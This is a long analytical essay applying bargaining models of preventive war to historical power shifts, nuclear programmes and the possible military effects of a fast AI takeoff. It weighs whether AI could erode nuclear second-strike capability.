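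Waiting until the last round also requires S to know when that is. If S could only guess, it might wait until R was already too strong to fight. But S may also be unsure whether R's growing strength threatens it, which is a reason to wait. Powell's *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996) models a declining state, based on Britain in the 1930s, that does not know how much a rising state wants. S prefers to satisfy R's aims if they are limited and to fight if they are unlimited.

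The earlier S stands firm, the stronger it will be in any war that follows, but the more likely that war is to be unnecessary. Powell finds that S generally tries to appease R through a series of concessions. So even when a shift is fast enough that S would fight a rival it knew had unlimited aims, S may spend the early years finding out R's aims.

### Steady, sudden and early rises

Two shifts of the same size and duration can have different results. Suppose R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95 over ten years, and S makes the offers. With d = 0.2 and a 5% discount rate, S goes to war if R's later chance of winning, after discounting, will exceed its present chance by more than 0.25.

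If the rise is steady, at 4.5 points a year, the difference is never more than about 0.08. S becomes as weak as in any of the other examples, but ten years of benefits compensate it, and it never gains by attacking. If the whole rise comes in the last two years, the difference at the start of year 8 is 0.36, and S attacks before R's chance of winning has risen. If most of the rise comes in the first two years, S attacks immediately.

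A forecast that R will overtake S "within ten years" is therefore not enough to determine whether S has reason to fight. S's reason to fight depends on the steepest large stretch of the path. A long period of slow growth followed by rapid growth is as dangerous as the rapid growth alone. During the slow period, S's government could not foresee the rapid growth from annual figures unless it could also see the cause.

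The steady rise passes peacefully only because S can hold R to the best terms that R could credibly offer. If R sets the terms, S never gets more than its war payoff, and R must compensate it each year for the power it loses. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* models this case. R makes all the offers, and in each round it must compensate S for what S loses by waiting until the next round to fight. R can draw only on that round's benefits, so S fights if its loss exceeds their total.

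In the example, S can expect 0.4 of the benefit each year by fighting, so R can offer it at most 0.6 a year on top of that. For each percentage point that R gains by next year, S loses about 0.16 in present value. The extra 0.6 is enough to make up for a rise of 3.75 points a year, and S attacks if power shifts faster. In general, the limit is r × (p + d/(1 − d)) a year, which is also calculated from the model.

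A steady rise from 0.5 to 0.95 would therefore have to take at least 12 years to pass peacefully, instead of 4.7. With a discount rate of 2%, it would have to take 30 years. This makes Krainin's slow and persistent shifts look much more dangerous. This case is perhaps the more realistic one, since a state that grows stronger usually gains influence over the terms too. Real negotiations probably fall between the two extremes, so the minimum in the example would be between about 5 and 12 years.

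When R sets the terms, the limit is a speed in points per year. It does not depend on the length of a round, because shorter rounds reduce the benefits available in each round and S's loss of power in each round by the same proportion. Round length matters in Powell's one-period condition only because that condition compares the shift in one round with the savings from avoiding war over all future years.

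In Powell's model, the size of the benefit can also vary from round to round, for instance as economic conditions change. When there is less to divide, R has less to offer S, and war becomes more likely even if power shifts no faster than before. Suppose a slump halves this year's benefit but leaves later years and S's war payoff unchanged. R can then offer only 0.1 more than the 0.4 S could expect from fighting, which lowers the speed limit from 3.75 points to less than one.

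Anything that lets R hand over more at once has the opposite effect. Powell mentions borrowing on capital markets and help from third parties, such as foreign aid. If R could borrow against its future gains and pay S today, it could compensate S for a much faster shift. But lenders would have to trust R to repay them once it was strong, so R might face the same commitment problem with them.

Powell adds a reason to doubt that real shifts are often large enough to cause war. States choose how much to spend on their armed forces, so if S's economy falls behind, S can move money from civilian to military use and offset at least part of the change in the odds. A large change in resources may therefore produce only a small change in power.

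This objection is strongest for slow shifts, because only a gradual shift gives S time to raise armies and build weapons. Rearming also uses up some of the benefits that make peace attractive, which is what worried Eisenhower. But S can remove its own motive for war without cancelling the whole shift. If rearmament held R's chance of winning to 0.75 instead of 0.95, and S could secure the best terms that R could credibly offer, S would have no reason to attack however quickly the shift came.

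## Whether past power shifts were large and fast enough

Power has almost never shifted between great powers as fast as the one-period condition requires. If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, the condition requires a shift of at least 25 percentage points in one year. Krainin reports Powell's measurements of the shifts between pairs of great powers from 1816 to 1990. The largest one-year change was 6.8%, between Britain and Russia in 1925–26. Among pairs that were not at war with each other, only 0.73% had an annual change above 5%.

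### Resources and chances of winning

These figures come from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on states and wars. Its capability index combines a country's total and urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Suppose each percent of change in the index adds a full percentage point to R's chance of winning. Even the change of 1925–26 would then have met the condition only if war destroyed less than about 6% of the value at stake. After the First World War, few governments could have expected a war to destroy so little.

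In the other versions of the model, smaller rises in power would cause war. The table gives the rises that would do so if R starts with even odds of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the value.

| Version of the model | Rise in R's chance of winning that causes war |
|---|---|
| One-period condition, very patient states | 25 points in one year |
| One-period condition, r = 5% | 29 points in one year |
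| Multi-period condition, r = 5% | 9.6 points a year for 4.7 years |
| Multi-period condition, r = 2% | 3.8 points a year for 11.8 years |
| R sets the terms, r = 5% | 3.75 points in one year |
| R sets the terms, r = 2% | 1.5 points in one year |

No pair in Powell's data comes near the one-period thresholds. For a government with a 2% discount rate, changes of less than 4% a year would be enough if they lasted about twelve years, but single-year figures don't show how many pairs kept up that pace. If R sets the terms, the 1925–26 change between Britain and Russia was fast enough at either discount rate, but the two countries stayed at peace.

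One likely reason is that the index measures resources, which do not translate evenly into chances of winning. Extra Russian soldiers or steel would have done little against an island with a much larger navy. The index can also understate a shift in power, because a small change in resources sometimes ruins a state's best plan for winning.

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, argues that the declining state's military strategy largely decides whether a shift leads to war. Under an attrition strategy, an army attacks the enemy's main force head-on until losses make that force collapse. Under a manoeuvre strategy, the army goes around or through the enemy's line to cut off the command and communications behind it, as Germany's Schlieffen Plan was meant to do in 1914. A successful manoeuvre wins quickly and with few losses, but it depends on a weak point in the enemy's defences,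 which a rival may fix as it grows stronger.

A state with such a plan therefore expects a war to do it little damage now but to go much worse later, even if its rival's economy is growing only gradually. In the notation used here, d is small and p is about to jump. Lee adds that manoeuvre relies on deception, so the rising state tends to underestimate its rival and offer too little. A state that can only fight by attrition has no such plan to lose, and both sides can count its troops.

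Lee compared this theory with three others on twelve shifts of power among the great powers between 1860 and 1945. In most cases, the theory correctly predicted war or peace from the declining state's strategy. Germany attacked in 1914, while Russia had responded peacefully when its economy fell behind Germany's in the 1870s and 1880s. However, twelve cases is a small sample, and a government that already wants a war has good reason to plan to win it quickly, so the strategy may be partly a result of the decision to fight.

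### Statistical tests of the preventive motive

The models depend on how leaders expect power to change, which nobody can observe directly. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to get around this by building a statistical model to forecast states' future power and using its forecasts as a measure of what leaders expected. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war went up, another state became more likely to start a war against it.

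This matches the models closely, since the declining state is the one that attacks. But a researcher's forecast may differ from what a cabinet believed at the time. The result also shows the direction of the effect but does not establish that the danger increases sharply once a shift passes a certain size, which Powell's condition implies. And because war between any two states in a given year is very unlikely, even a large proportional increase in the risk may leave it small.

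In an earlier study, *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) defined the preventive motive in measurable terms and counted how often it was present when wars broke out. The motive was often present in both types of state pairs he examined, but it had no consistent statistical effect on the probability of war.

The two results may be compatible. In the models, only a decline too large or too fast to compensate for leads to war. A study that records only whether the motive is present groups the few dangerous declines with the many harmless ones, so it may find no effect. Bell and Johnson's measure increases with the size of the expected change, which could be why they found one. This is only a guess, since the studies also define the motive differently.

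*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of online course notes, runs a much simpler test, using data from 1816 to 2010 on pairs of states that are neighbours or include a major power. It checks whether a change in relative capability in the coming year makes a militarized dispute, which can be a threat or show of force as well as a war, more likely this year. The effect is statistically significant but negligible in practice. The average yearly change was 0.08 on the notes' scale, which for two equal countries means that one goes from 50% to about 52% of their combined capability. The data do not show which state started a dispute, so the test cannot separate preventive attacks from demands by a rising state.

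In a laboratory, researchers can set the size of the shift. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had participants play a two-stage bargaining game in which the rising power makes an offer at each stage and the declining power decides whether to fight. Participants fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, as the models predict, though they risked much less than governments do.

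### How declining great powers have behaved

Great powers in economic decline have been more peaceful than the preventive-war argument might suggest. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, identified eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by share of economic production for at least five years. In one to four of these cases, war broke out close to the change in rank. Declining great powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to initiate a dispute with another state.

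They also found that the faster a state declined, the more it cut its military spending and avoided disputes. This can be consistent with the models, even though faster decline makes war more likely in them. A fall in economic ranking usually involves a small yearly change in power, and the models predict that S will accept a worse deal as long as the shift stays below the threshold. A state that falls faster, but not fast enough to make fighting worthwhile, should give up more.

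Most states in the record that lost their rank accepted the loss. But a great power that kept its rank by fighting a successful preventive war would not appear among the eighteen cases, so the record may understate how often states fought to avoid losing rank.

MacDonald and Parent found little sign that declining states offset their losses by spending more on arms, as Powell suggested they could. Over five years, military spending grew by 2.2% in declining great powers and 8.4% in the others. States in steep decline turned to allies instead, signing an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, about twice as many as the average great power. Like arms, allies can raise S's chance of winning, and they can do so faster than new armies.

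Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, dispute power transition theory's claim that war is most likely when a challenger catches up with the dominant state. In their model, a predictable shift has the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's capabilities. They also find that wars over power shifts are more likely when states expect war to do less damage.

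They argue that the great wars happened because nobody expected them to be so large. In 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and the other powers then joined in. If leaders expect a short local war, the expected destruction d that affects their decision may be far below the destruction that follows. If anyone had applied the formula in July 1914 using the actual destruction of the First World War, it would probably have predicted peace.

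### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union

A country's first nuclear weapons are the closest historical equivalent to a large, sudden shift in power. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. American leaders knew their monopoly would end, but did not go to war to keep it.

The models can account for this because nuclear weapons change the cost of war as well as the odds. Suppose that the United States had an 80% chance of winning an early war, that Soviet weapons would reduce this to 50%, and that an early war would destroy a fifth of the benefit. The United States could then expect 0.64 of the benefit by fighting early. If a later war were no more destructive, the Soviet Union could expect 0.4 by fighting then. These shares add up to more than the whole benefit, and the condition for war holds even at a 5% discount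 rate.

If both sides have nuclear weapons, however, a later war might destroy three fifths of the benefit. The Soviet Union could then expect only 0.2 from fighting, so it could credibly promise the United States as much as 0.8, more than the 0.64 available from an early war. In this example, peace holds because the Soviet bomb makes victory worth much less, even though it increases the Soviet chance of winning.

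The conclusion reverses if the Soviet Union sets the terms after the shift. A later war would be as disastrous for the United States, leaving it with an expected 0.2 as well, so it might have to accept 0.2 in peace and would do better to attack early. Whether a new nuclear arsenal gives rivals a reason for preventive war therefore depends on how much its owner can gain by threatening a war that would ruin both sides. The Soviet Union did not gain control of Western Europe by threatening nuclear war, which suggests that such threats gained less than the most pessimistic Americans feared. The figures are invented, and nobody could have known in 1949 which case applied.

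In a 1953 letter to Dulles, President Eisenhower raised a different worry, the cost of staying armed forever. In Powell's model, that cost can cause war even if neither side's chance of winning ever changes.

The cost of deterrence also makes a shift in power more dangerous. If the two states spend a share g of their combined resources on arms every year, and the winner of a war could stop spending it, the surplus from avoiding war falls from d to d − g. For very patient states, the shift needed to cause war becomes

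Δ > (d − g)/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2 and no spending on arms, the threshold is the familiar 25 points. If the two states spend a tenth of their resources on arms, it falls to 12.5. The formula combines two of Powell's conditions and assumes that the cost of arms stays the same after the shift. It suggests that an arms race can make a shift dangerous without making it larger or faster.

By this reasoning, the United States had the strongest case for war before the Soviet arsenal became large. Each additional Soviet bomb raised d, and a war that would destroy half of everything is worse than spending a tenth on deterrence forever. Eisenhower kept paying for deterrence. His letter is evidence that he followed the argument to its conclusion, but not that he came close to acting on it. Even an early war would have meant fighting a large Soviet army in Europe, which would have been far more destructive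 than a raid on a few laboratories.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Past attacks on nuclear programmes have targeted countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. Levy notes that the United States debated a strike on North Korean facilities in 1994. It did not strike, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

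A successful strike on a programme can destroy much less than a war would, and when d is small, a small shift is enough to justify a strike. If an attack would destroy 2% of the value at stake, Powell's threshold for very patient states is about 2 points. However, a strike usually delays a programme rather than ending it, so its benefit depends on how long the delay lasts.

Suppose that a bomb would raise a country's chance of winning a war against Israel from 0.1 to 0.3, that the country would set the terms afterwards, and that a full war would destroy a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2). Israel would then lose 16% of the benefits in every later year. At a 5% discount rate, delaying the bomb by ten years is worth about 6% of the whole stream of benefits, and delaying it by two years about 1.5%. A strike would therefore be worthwhile only if the government expected to lose very little from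 it or to delay the bomb for a long time. This simple extension of the model leaves out the possibility that the attack makes the target more determined to build a bomb.

Each of Israel's raids in 1981 and 2007 was a single air strike on one site, and neither led to a war. The 2025 attack on Iran hit several sites and led to an exchange of missiles. North Korea could have answered a strike by shelling Seoul, which is within range of its artillery. The difference in expected retaliation may explain these decisions just as well as any difference in the size of the threat.

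*Unfair Fights*, a study of preventive conflict and early nuclear programmes, offers another explanation. Using bargaining models, it concludes that preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is larger, partly because the stronger side loses less in a war. It also concludes that shifts that bring a rising state level with its rival are not especially dangerous. This agrees with the arithmetic for T*, in which a dominant state has reason to fight over a slower shift than an equal does. It also fits the raids, since Israel's air force was far superior to those of the countries it bombed.

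A nuclear programme can make an attack more tempting, but most states that completed one did so without suffering a preventive attack. China and Pakistan both had enemies with strong reasons to stop them, yet no rival bombed their programmes before they built nuclear weapons.

Other things besides nuclear weapons can cause sudden shifts. Levy cites Japan's 1904 attack on Russia, which came as Russia was completing the railway that would let it move troops to East Asia. Japan could judge how long it had because the shift came from a single project with a foreseeable end, unlike a gradual change in population or output.

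### Few cases and disputed labels

Historians and political scientists disagree about which wars were preventive. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is consistent with preventive reasoning. It also counts as preventive China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, and attributes the latter to Egypt's acquisition of new weapons. The Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) described the approaching war with Iraq as the first preventive war by any democracy. This conflicts with counting Israel's attack as preventive, because Israel was a democracy in 1956. The Iraq war rested on a mistaken belief that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes.

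It is hard to label a war preventive because a leader who expects to weaken usually has other reasons to fight too. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, compiled data on wars since 1648 and concluded that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security or material interest, and far more often fought for standing, meaning their rank and the respect of others. He finds no support for either power transition theory or rationalist theories of war. His result depends on judging which motive mattered most, which is difficult when a government fears losing both power and status. But it is a serious objection to treating every war by a declining state as a response to shifting power.

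The evidence supports a preventive motive commonly influencing governments, but gives much weaker support to the idea that this motive alone makes great powers fight. Few wars between great powers are even plausible examples of this, and historians still argue about the strongest one, Germany's decision to go to war in 1914.

Eighteen declines and twelve power shifts, many of them probably the same events, are too few to estimate the risk precisely. Even if the true chance of war during a decline were one in five, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no more than one war in eighteen declines. None of the yearly changes in Powell's data comes close to the 25 points needed to test his condition. The peaceful record of slow shifts fits the models, but it provides almost no direct evidence about what a great power would do if it expected to lose most of its power within a year or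 two.

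## How quickly and how far AI could shift military power

AI might shift power within months, much faster than any shift in Powell's data, so applying the formulas to AI requires other evidence of how long R's chance of winning would take to rise and how high it would go. Both depend on the AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. They also depend on how soon armies could use the resulting technology and whether nuclear weapons would still protect the weaker state.

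### Fast and slow takeoff

The best-known account of AI takeoff is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. In his account, the speed of a takeoff equals the skilled effort put into improving the AI, divided by how hard the AI is to improve further. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to that effort, so he thought an explosive takeoff was more likely than a gradual one.

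Bostrom also asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If the takeoff lasted days, the leader would probably finish before the next project had begun, but over decades many projects would go through it at the same time, and none would be likely to get far ahead.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected something more gradual. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, someone would build a slightly weaker one, which would already be changing the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by past standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% takes 23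 years to double.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was one of the first formal models of a takeoff. Davidson estimated the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His median was about three years, and he gave about a one in four chance of less than a year.

These definitions cover different periods. Davidson's measure ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so someone who expects three years on Davidson's measure could expect either days or decades on Bostrom's. Christiano's measure is the closest to military power because it requires AI to have changed what the economy produces.

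### What the evidence shows in late 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff first wrote code themselves, then used short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 used agents that could write and edit code on their own.

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers argued in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research and development (R&D) could compress years of progress into months or less. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The researchers point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers,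 who would then help build better AI systems.

*The window for action may close* (Stan 2026), written in a personal capacity, cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. According to the paper, Anthropic says that the share of its R&D done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies' claims rest on their own measurements, and AI doing a large share of the work does not imply an equally large gain in speed.

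If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. It would go five times as fast if AI did 80% of the work, and a hundred times as fast if it did 99%. A very fast takeoff therefore depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest to automate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would accelerate without more researchers or chips. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable and so better at research. Progress accelerates by itself if, counting both effects, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

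Suppose a 10% improvement raises the rate of discovery by 4% directly and by 5% through more capable AI researchers. The total of 9% is less than the 10% improvement, so growth slows. If the second effect were 7%, the total would be 11% and growth would speed up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been far too weak, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

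To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and his co-authors measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They say the figure seems to have been rising recently, but that both their data and their model are very uncertain.

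AI can still improve quickly below this threshold, because companies keep adding chips and staff. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic measure of training has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Almost all of that drop came before AI could do much of the research.

An acceleration might also be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts in which AI speeds up only one part of the work. If two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient, the run still needs about half as much computing as before. Further gains then depend on the other process.

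Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points to another limit, the time needed to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. If that takes at least six months, there can be no more than two rounds a year, however large the gain in each. Ord finds that growth that would reach infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Either kind of growth would alarm a military rival if it produced years of progress within a few months.

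Experts still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some saw signs that fully automated AI research was coming, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The evidence that AI contributes to AI research has since become much stronger, but the evidence that its contribution will set off a self-sustaining acceleration is still weak. The best available estimate puts the contribution below the level needed for that.

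People who expect a gradual takeoff can also think it is close. Christiano, who has long expected a gradual takeoff, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### Small leads in a fast takeoff

R's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two states. If both went through the takeoff together, the odds might hardly change. If R is ahead, the size of the shift depends on how long its lead is and how fast AI is improving.

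Suppose that R is six months ahead of S. If AI progress becomes ten times faster and S stays six months behind, R's lead will equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues warn that modest leads could become decisive in this way, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A faster takeoff would therefore tend to make the shift in power larger as well as quicker, so the size and speed of the shift should not be chosen independently in the formulas.

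S might catch up by stealing R's work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites some analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If S could copy R's systems within a few months, R would have to use its advantage almost immediately or lose it. But copying the systems might not let S catch up if they need a lot of computing power, since S can steal software much more easily than data centres.

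### From AI to usable military power

An AI lead becomes a military lead in three stages, which can run at different speeds. AI systems become more capable, firms and armed forces adopt them, and then the armed forces learn to win battles with them. Even if takeoff lasted six months in the laboratory, it could take ten years to change R's chance of winning a war.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, they expect technology to advance as much in under ten years as it otherwise would in a century. They expect mathematics, computer science and other fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments to lag behind.

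Many weapons fall in the slower group because engineers have to physically test aircraft, missiles and sensors. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possible split between narrow ability, which improves algorithms, and broad ability, which is useful to the rest of the economy. If only the narrow kind accelerates, a company could report rapid progress in AI research while factories and armies change much more slowly.

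In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon explains why new military ideas take time to become military power. Suppose an AI designs an excellent way to use swarms of drones. Someone still has to build factories and set up production, which involves a thousand small decisions. The armed forces then have to make thousands more to make the drones usable in combat, and soldiers or robots have to train with them. The people who make these decisions have different goals and information, and a brilliant design does not settle their disagreements.

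Fearon concludes that AI might add most to the military power of the state that uses it to make its defence industry radically more productive. Doing this would depend more on whether the government can reorganise a large industry than on whether the state has the best AI.

These delays are much shorter for cyberattacks, which need no factories. An AI that finds a weakness in a rival's networks can exploit it the same day. Fearon grants that a state might gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least in the short run, if its AI could remove every intrusion from its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether the target would notice in advance.

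A delay can also postpone the shift without slowing it, as in the earlier examples of a late rise. Production often works this way, with long preparation followed by a rapid increase in output. If R spends nine years building factories and fields all its new drones in the tenth, the shift takes only one year. The delay still gives S time to arm itself or find allies, if it can see what R is preparing.

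### Whether a secure second strike would survive

When both states have nuclear weapons, tanks and economic output add much less to R's chance of winning than they once did. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a crisis between two nuclear states to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war prevails. North Korea has less than a tenth of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

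AI would overturn this only if it took away S's secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any first attack. Some writers think it might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, among works that raise the concern that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or provide an impenetrable missile defence.

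Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND begin their 2025 list of five national security problems with "the sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons". The second problem is a broader shift in the global balance of power. A decisive weapon that emerged suddenly would produce a large shift within months, whereas a broad shift through economic growth would probably take years.

Fearon argues in his chapter that neither is likely enough to justify an intense arms race or an attack on a rival's AI programme. He intends this to apply to everything from current AI models to superintelligence. To disarm a well-prepared rival, R would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and other components would have to work exactly as planned.

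A disarming strike that depends on many steps needs each one to be extremely reliable. If it has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole strike succeeds only 37% of the time. To reach 95%, every step would have to work about 99.995% of the time. R could not check these success rates, because nobody can rehearse the complete attack against a real enemy. AI might produce better simulations, but they would still rest on untested assumptions, and Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether their predictions were any better.

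S could also make the task harder at moderate cost. It could add decoys, separate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and move its forces at random, so that no computer could predict their movements. If AI made submarines easy to find in the open ocean, China or Russia could keep some of them in large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships and submarines. Fearon draws on the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data needed to track every target may be too hard for any computer.

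Missile defence would have to be almost perfect. A defence with a 99% chance of stopping each incoming warhead would have only about a 5% chance of stopping 300 of them. S could also send missiles on unpredictable paths or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon mentions nuclear devices smuggled across a border, as drugs are, and uncrewed submarines released near a port. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, its long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it was concerned about American missile defence.

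Fearon expects AI to matter more in conventional war, where it could help a state take or hold territory that a rival values less than its survival. He cites drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that such systems will favour defenders once both sides have them, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. Widespread cyberattacks might discourage war by making leaders less confident that any complex operation will work.

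### The case against Fearon

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. It suggests that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to put the chance of a decisive advantage above zero, but not to put it high. Fearon answers that if analysts may imagine any power that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, and discussing anything else would be pointless.

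The delays Fearon describes also slow the defender, so his argument is weaker for a fast takeoff. S needs time to build decoys, disperse its forces and secure its communications, and its own bureaucracy and shipyards may be slow. S could keep up in a takeoff that lasted decades, but if R learned to track submarines within a year, S might go several years without a reliable response. Fearon acknowledges that time lags could matter in protecting conventional missile forces, and that AI could weaken a state's second strike until the state adapts its current arrangements.

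His argument about testing affects both sides too, since neither R nor S can be sure whether a disarming strike would work. R can also practise parts of such a strike in peacetime. If it quietly followed all of S's submarines for several months, it would know that it could find them, even if it had never tried to sink them all at once.

The 1,000-step calculation also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. A single cyberattack on S's command system might disable hundreds of weapons at once, leaving far fewer steps that could fail. Fearon replies that such damage would probably be temporary, so R would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before S recovered. R's success would then depend mainly on how long S's command system was disabled, which nobody can know for an AI that does not yet exist.

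R might also gain a great deal without removing S's nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that nuclear risk protects a state on matters it considers vital, but much of what great powers dispute is less important to them, such as distant islands, trade routes and influence over smaller states. If R could win every conventional battle over such things, S would have to threaten nuclear war or give way. Taiwan is a hard case because both China and the United States might care enough about it to run a serious nuclear risk.

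The size of the shift therefore depends on what the war would be about. Nuclear weapons would probably keep R's chance of complete victory close to what it was in a war for S's own territory, but a lead in AI could plausibly make R the clear favourite in a regional war.

Even if Fearon is right, S's leaders might think otherwise. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warn that a state might attack a rival it believed was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Such fears could make S act as if the shift were large.

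Fearon's case is strongest for the long run and for wars of conquest between well-armed nuclear states, and weakest for the first years after a very fast takeoff, when defences built for an earlier period might face entirely new threats. He doubts that leaders would launch a planned first strike even if AI made one more likely to succeed, because few political goals would be worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side feared the other might strike first.

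### Assumed ranges for duration and size

None of this evidence measures R's chance of winning a war, so any estimate of it depends heavily on judgement. The ranges in the table are assumptions. They all start from even odds, and the duration covers only the years in which R's chance of winning rises, not any earlier preparation.

The durations are based on how long it takes to field weapons. A major weapon system often takes ten years or more to go from design to service. If AI doubled the speed, this would take about five years, and at ten times the speed it would take about one. Cyber weapons could arrive within months. The assumed size of the shift depends mainly on whether S keeps a working second strike. If it does, R's chance of winning rises only a little in a war over S's vital interests but could rise considerably in a regional war. If S loses its second strike, R becomes almost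 certain to win.

| View | Years over which R's chance of winning rises (assumed) | R's final chance of winning, from 0.5 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, and S keeps its second strike | 10 to 30 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Fast takeoff, armed forces adapt slowly, and S keeps its second strike | 5 to 15 | 0.55 to 0.7 |
| Fast takeoff gives R an early lead in a regional war, and S keeps its second strike | 0.5 to 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
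| Slow takeoff, but R's industry pulls far ahead and S's second strike gradually weakens | 10 to 20 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Fast takeoff gives R a decisive strategic advantage | 0.25 to 3 | 0.9 to 0.99 |

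## What fast and slow takeoff imply in the models

The multi-period condition shows which of these ranges would give S a reason to attack. S attacks if R's later chance of winning, discounted for the years the shift takes, exceeds R's present chance by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value at stake that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, this threshold is 0.25. Equivalently, if the difference between the discounted later chance and the present chance is x, S attacks as long as war would destroy less than x/(1 + x) of the value.

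The table applies this to six possible takeoffs at a 5% discount rate. In each, R starts with a 0.5 chance of winning, which rises to 0.95 in the first five takeoffs and 0.99 in the last. In the last takeoff, R can then win a war that destroys only 2% of the value.

| Takeoff | Discounted rise in R's chance | Largest loss S would accept in a war now | Loss a war now would cause | Does S attack? |
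|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within four weeks | 0.45 | 31% | 20% | Yes |
| Steady over two years | 0.36 | 27% | 20% | Yes |
| Steady over ten years | 0.08 | 8% | 20% | No |
| Eight quiet years, then a steep rise over two | 0.08 today, 0.36 in year eight | 8% today, 27% in year eight | 20% | Yes, in year eight |
| Within four weeks, and both sides keep a secure second strike | 0.45 | 31% | 60% | No |
| Within one year, and R gains a decisive strategic advantage | 0.44 | 85% | 60% | Yes |

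### From weeks to decades

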